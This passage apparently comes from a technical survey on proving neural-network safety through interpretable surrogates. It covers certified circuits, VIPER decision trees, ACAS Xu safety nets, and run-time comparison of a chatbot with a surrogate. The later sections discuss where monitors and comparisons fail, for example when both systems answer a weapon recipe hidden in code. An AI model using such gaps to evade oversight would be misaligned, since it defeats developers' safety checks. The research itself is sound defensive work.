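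Researchers have since extended compact proofs to networks with MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof of how an MLP helps a small network add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. But people still had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which uses a single list of features to reconstruct a network's activations at many layers. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bound was too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model, though not within a single MLP layer.

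Part of the error arises because the proof approximates each neuron by its strongest feature, although several features act on it. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the neuron's total input from features. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. In one layer, a crosscoder trained with the penalty and reduced to the strongest feature at each neuron retained 63% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for one trained without the penalty. The penalty reduces δ but does not change K, which is a property of the network.

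### Verifying a network and its circuit together

In the earlier section on circuits, every score came from a finite set of prompts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead look for circuits that provably match a network throughout a continuous region of inputs. They place the network and the circuit side by side with a shared input, much as Xiang and Shao do, and use a verifier to check whether any input in the region makes the outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ.

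The search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the remaining circuit passes a test. Hadad and colleagues compared two tests. One measures the difference between the circuit and the network on sampled inputs, and the other requires a proof for the whole region, made up of small neighbourhoods around chosen images. They repeated the search on 100 batches of images for each of four tasks: small photographs, handwritten digits, traffic signs, and pictures from a taxiing aircraft. They measured circuit size in neurons for the digits and in convolutional filters for the other tasks.

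| Task | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold throughout the region, as the method guarantees. Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere close to the images used to find them, although they had passed their own tests. The certified circuits are 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones, so they are only slightly less simple, but finding them took much longer than the sampled searches, which took under a second.

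A second guarantee deals with the choice of ablation. The verifier lets the removed components take any values that inputs in the region could produce, instead of setting them to zero or to an average. Under this test, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values stayed within the tolerance. All the certified circuits of similar size did, but they took 3 to 90 minutes each.

Having both guarantees also improves the search. When two components cancel, as in the earlier example with four edges, removing either one can break the circuit even though removing both would not. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop too early. Hadad and colleagues prove that when a circuit must satisfy both guarantees, and the regions meet certain conditions, adding components can never break it. A single pass through the components then produces a circuit from which no component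 or group of components can be removed without breaking it.

The word "certified" can also refer to something else entirely. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a circuit will not change if someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples used to find it. They run a circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the examples and keep the components that it selects almost every time. If each subset omits a share p of the examples, and a component must appear in more than a share τ of the subsets, the number of changes the circuit can withstand is

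r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. Anani and colleagues report that these circuits are smaller than ordinary ones and more accurate on unfamiliar images. But the certificate covers only the stability of the search. A method that makes the same mistake on every subset would produce a stable circuit that disagrees with the network.

### What the certificates cover

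A proof that a circuit matches a network to within δ establishes the network's safety only if the circuit also stays more than δ away from the unsafe threshold, which Hadad and colleagues do not test. Choosing a larger δ makes the match easier to prove, so the proof means little to a reader who doesn't know how δ compares with the circuit's distance from that threshold.

The certificates also don't cover images outside the chosen neighbourhoods, and the networks are small vision models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the largest models, but expect their method to scale as verifiers improve.

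As with testing, the surrogate may be unnecessary, because a verifier that can compare it with the network could often check directly whether the network is safe. Merging neurons avoids this problem because g is built so that g ≥ f, and the verifier needs to examine only g. With the other methods, a surrogate is useful if one bound on ε can help answer many safety questions, or if people can't write down what "safe" means.

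For a chatbot, the second case is the usual one. Nobody has a formula for "harmful answer", so a verifier has nothing to check. There are also far more possible inputs than in these experiments. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ requests of 20 tokens, compared with 16.8 million lists in the task of finding the largest number. Teuber and colleagues note that it is comparatively easy to specify that one network must behave like another. A surrogate that people had read and approved could therefore serve as the definition of safe behaviour, and the proof would need to show only that the network stays close to it. Such a surrogate would have to be both readable and accurate everywhere. The ACAS Xu surrogates have tight error bounds but are not readable, while the explanation of how a transformer finds the largest of four numbers fits in a sentence but guarantees an accuracy of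 only 70%.

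## Deploying the surrogate or falling back to a trusted system

A developer who has found disagreements and can't prove them harmless can run the surrogate in place of the network, use the network only where it agrees with a trusted system, narrow the safety claim, or give up the claim.

If the surrogate replaces the network, the safety argument depends on how often the surrogate fails, not on how often the two disagree. Replacement therefore helps only if someone can make the surrogate safe. Missed hazards, where the surrogate wrongly predicts a safe output, become harmless because the network's unsafe output never reaches anyone. But false alarms, where it wrongly predicts an unsafe output, become real failures. For example, the rule "refuse if the request names a weapon" wrongly predicts that the chatbot will explain how to poison a neighbour. If the rule decided which requests to answer,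 that explanation would go out, and harmful answers to ordinary traffic would rise from 5% to 7%.

### Training a tree to take over

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed for this purpose, extracts a decision tree from a network that controls something step by step, such as a player in a video game. It gives more weight to states where a mistake would be costly. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the network can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual choices. Let V(s) be the total if it follows its usual choices from the start. The weight is the cost of the worst possible action:

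ℓ(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

In Pong, a player moves a paddle to return a ball. When the ball is far away, ℓ(s) is close to zero because the player has time to correct a wrong move. When the ball is about to arrive, a wrong move can lose the point, so ℓ(s) is large.

VIPER repeats four steps:

1. Play the game with the current tree (in the first round, with the network) and record the states that occur.
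2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from all the data, choosing states in proportion to ℓ(s).
4. Fit a tree to that sample with a standard algorithm.

At the end, the method keeps the best tree from any round. Letting the tree choose the moves matters because a tree that moves slightly differently from the network soon reaches states the network never visits.

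Fidelity can be a poor guide to how well a replacement will perform. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which a policy that matches the best policy in every state but one receives no reward, while another that differs from it in nearly every state receives almost the maximum.

They tried VIPER on two versions of Pong, on balancing a pole on a moving cart, and on a simulated running robot called half-cheetah.

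| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward | Property checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Small changes to a state leave the action the same |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The player never loses |
| Cart and pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

The first three rewards are the highest possible. On Atari Pong, the tree received positions and speeds instead of the pixels the network used. Checking how much a state could change before the tree's action changed took under three seconds per state. For another network trained on the same positions and speeds, a verifier called Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds to run the same check on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

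### The ball near the edge

The tree for simplified Pong played perfectly in trials, but the verifier found a way for it to lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Such a case can easily go unnoticed in trials, since even 50 games without a loss would rule out only loss rates above about 6%.

Bastani and colleagues traced the loss to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region, ran the verifier again, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. Each check took under five seconds.

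The original network did not lose from this starting position, so imitation introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues point out that they cannot know whether the network loses from other positions. The repaired tree is therefore the safer choice, even though it disagrees with a network that has no known fault.

The proof for the game assumes that there is no friction and that the ball always has some minimum vertical speed. The proof for the cart is weaker because it covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove that a controller would bring the cart and pole to rest, but neither the network nor the tree copied from it did so. They had to train another tree on a controller designed to be stable. A replacement can inherit faults from the network it imitates, and verification may show only that the developer needs a different controller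 to imitate.

### What replacement costs

On half-cheetah, the tree earned about 4% less than the network, but the loss can be much larger. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes extracted trees whose tests can compare two features, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle. Trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but failed to control two simulated walking robots. Kohler and colleagues also question whether VIPER's weights allow smaller trees. Bastani and colleagues had needed 7,967 nodes for perfect play on Atari Pong without the weights, about ten times as many as with them. When Kohler and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted trees of the same size on Pong, the two did about equally well.

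A tree that a computer can verify may still be too large for a person to understand. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, say that this is often true of extracted policies, and study how to prune them. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, which extends VIPER to several agents, limit trees to six levels of tests. They judge the trees by performance because they intend to deploy them.

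A proof about a tree is worth much less if the network stays in control. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from networks that steer simulated drones. The trees had 97.9% fidelity, and the verified probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. To carry this result over to the networks, one has to allow for a disagreement at every step. With H steps and a disagreement rate of ε, the limit is

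Pr[network collides] ≤ Pr[tree collides] + H × ε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A limit above 1 does not constrain a probability. The total stays below 1% only if the tree and the network disagree on at most about one step in 29,000.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks directly and found collisions in 0.2% of episodes. This result is better evidence about the networks than the trees provide. Deploying the trees would remove the 4.2, but other sources of error would remain because the verification relies on estimates of how the other drones behave.

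### Keeping part of a trusted table

In aircraft collision avoidance, the network itself approximates a table. ACAS Xu, the system for unmanned aircraft from the previous section, was originally a table that gives an advisory, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", for each combination of positions, directions and speeds. The table takes over 2 gigabytes, according to *Reluplex* (2017), and researchers trained networks of less than 3 megabytes to replace it. The table defines the right answer, so every disagreement counts as an error by the network.

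These errors are concentrated in the states that matter most, those that need a turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the table. The networks matched it on 92% to 99% of states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states that need a turn. If 95% of states were clear of conflict, the first of these networks would have a fidelity of almost 96% while giving the wrong advisory in over 40% of the states that need a turn. In these figures, a weak turn in place of a strong one counts the same as no turn at all.

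One solution is to keep the table for the states where the network fails. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) does this with a "safety net". *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The method divides the possible states into boxes. For each box, a fast verifier tries to prove that every advisory the network could give there is consistent with the table. If it can't decide, slower verifiers try. The system stores the table's entries for any box without a proof. In flight, it uses the table if the current state lies in a stored box, and the network otherwise.

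The two best versions stored 162 and 39 kilobytes of the table, alongside networks of about 122 and 218 megabytes. However, the study covered 304,000 boxes with both aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude, so these sizes don't show how much of the full table would have to be stored.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every point in the tables, rather than proving anything about boxes, and stored each point where the network was wrong.

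| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network matches the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system always agrees with the table at these points. Between points, it rounds the aircraft's state to the nearest one, whereas the original system interpolates. Christensen and colleagues argue that the exhaustive check meets several objectives in the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning. The regulator acknowledges in that guidance that statistical bounds are usually too loose for large networks.

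For climbs and descents, the 2.23% of points that the network gets wrong take up over 99% of the memory. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need, but their simplified tables are far smaller. Stored as arrays with one byte per advisory, these tables would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than either hybrid. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the larger hybrid to about 20 MiB.

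Boniol and colleagues compress the table into decision diagrams instead of using a network. The diagrams resemble decision trees, except that different branches can share the same lower part, and they give exactly the table's advisory for every state. For one of the five tables, which covers nearly 90 million states, the diagram has 483,638 nodes. When a trusted table exists and compresses this well, there is little reason to use a network and then correct its errors.

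### Narrowing the claim

An aircraft can still collide when each advisory looks reasonable, because a collision depends on a sequence of advisories. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) guarantees that corrected versions of all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy written safety constraints, but those constraints apply to one advisory at a time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from near-collisions to check whether the original networks could lead an aircraft into one. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight. Within a minute they found cases where the aircraft came dangerously close, including one in which the network turned an aircraft back into the intruder's path.

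Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove a narrower claim. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe under the same assumptions. The proof took about 32 minutes. Just below that speed range, at 964 feet per second, they found a failure in the original system. A developer who wanted to rely on the proof would have to deploy the rounding version and use it only at the speeds the proof covers.

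Random testing would have suggested the wrong boundary. In 150 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, all the failures occurred at speeds of 452 feet per second or less, but the backward search found a failure at 882. The claim would still have been false if a developer had restricted it to speeds above 500 based on these simulations.

A narrower claim also helps only if the system can detect when it has left the domain the claim covers. An aircraft can check whether it is within a range of speeds because it can measure its own speed. A chatbot can likewise check a limit on the number of words in a request, but it can't reliably detect whether the request hides a weapon recipe in code.

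### Why language models are harder to replace

Nobody has a readable surrogate that could replace a general language model. The surrogates built by Ameisen et al. and Bushnaq et al. predict text much worse than the original models do, and nobody has verified that these surrogates are safe.

The aircraft hybrid can't be used here either, because no table lists the right answer to every request. A fallback model could replace the table, but someone would first have to show that the model was safe.

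A developer can still take particular decisions away from a language model. In the earlier example of drug doses, the pharmacist's table could set the dose while the model only explains it to the patient. This is close to what Rudin recommends. The claim about doses would then depend on the table, as long as software displays the dose directly and the model can't contradict it.

### Comparing the two at run time

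Another possibility is to run the surrogate and the network together, release an output only when they agree, and otherwise refuse or ask a person. Every released output is then one that the surrogate would also have given, so

Pr[unsafe output released] = Pr[f = g and g unsafe] ≤ Pr[g unsafe]

As with replacement, the safety argument doesn't depend on the disagreement rate. The rate is the share of inputs that need the fallback, so a lower rate is still better. The pair is at least as safe as the surrogate alone, but it must use the fallback to handle any request that the surrogate gets wrong.

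The comparison catches every missed hazard, because each one is a disagreement, but it can't catch errors that the network and the surrogate share. In the chatbot example, the chatbot is right wherever it disagrees with the rule, and both would answer the coded weapon recipe. The comparison would therefore send 10% of ordinary requests to the fallback without stopping any of the chatbot's harmful answers.

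A surrogate that explains the network more accurately can be less useful for checking it. A surrogate with 100% fidelity would never disagree with the network, so comparing their outputs would catch no errors. To check the network, a developer should fit the second system to correct outputs instead of the network's own, and try to make its errors differ from the network's.

Comparing outputs is also difficult when they are text. Two harmless answers rarely use the same words, so requiring an exact match would send almost everything to the fallback. Comparing only whether each system answers or refuses ignores the content of the answers. Judging whether two answers mean the same thing takes another model, which also makes mistakes. A monitor such as a probe avoids the comparison by checking directly for signs of harm, though it can miss hazards too.

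In tasks with many steps, even a low disagreement rate can trigger the fallback often. At the drones' rate of 2.1% per step, a drone would need the fallback about four times in a 200-step episode. If disagreements were independent, about 99% of full-length episodes would include at least one. The fallback must also be safe whenever it is triggered. A chatbot can usually refuse a request, but a drone that stops may block another drone.

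A run-time comparison can also show that the inputs have changed. If the chatbot's traffic shifted from ordinary users to people seeking harmful help, the disagreement rate would rise from 10% to 30%. The developer could then see that the original test results no longer apply, though not which answers were harmful. Farooq and Iqbal similarly recommend monitoring drones in use, because their verification covers only the starting positions they modelled.

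When none of these options works, the developer should withdraw the claim that the explanation was meant to support. The chatbot's rule can't show that harmful answers are rarer than one in a million, and rewording the claim won't change that. The developer may still have other evidence that the chatbot is safe.
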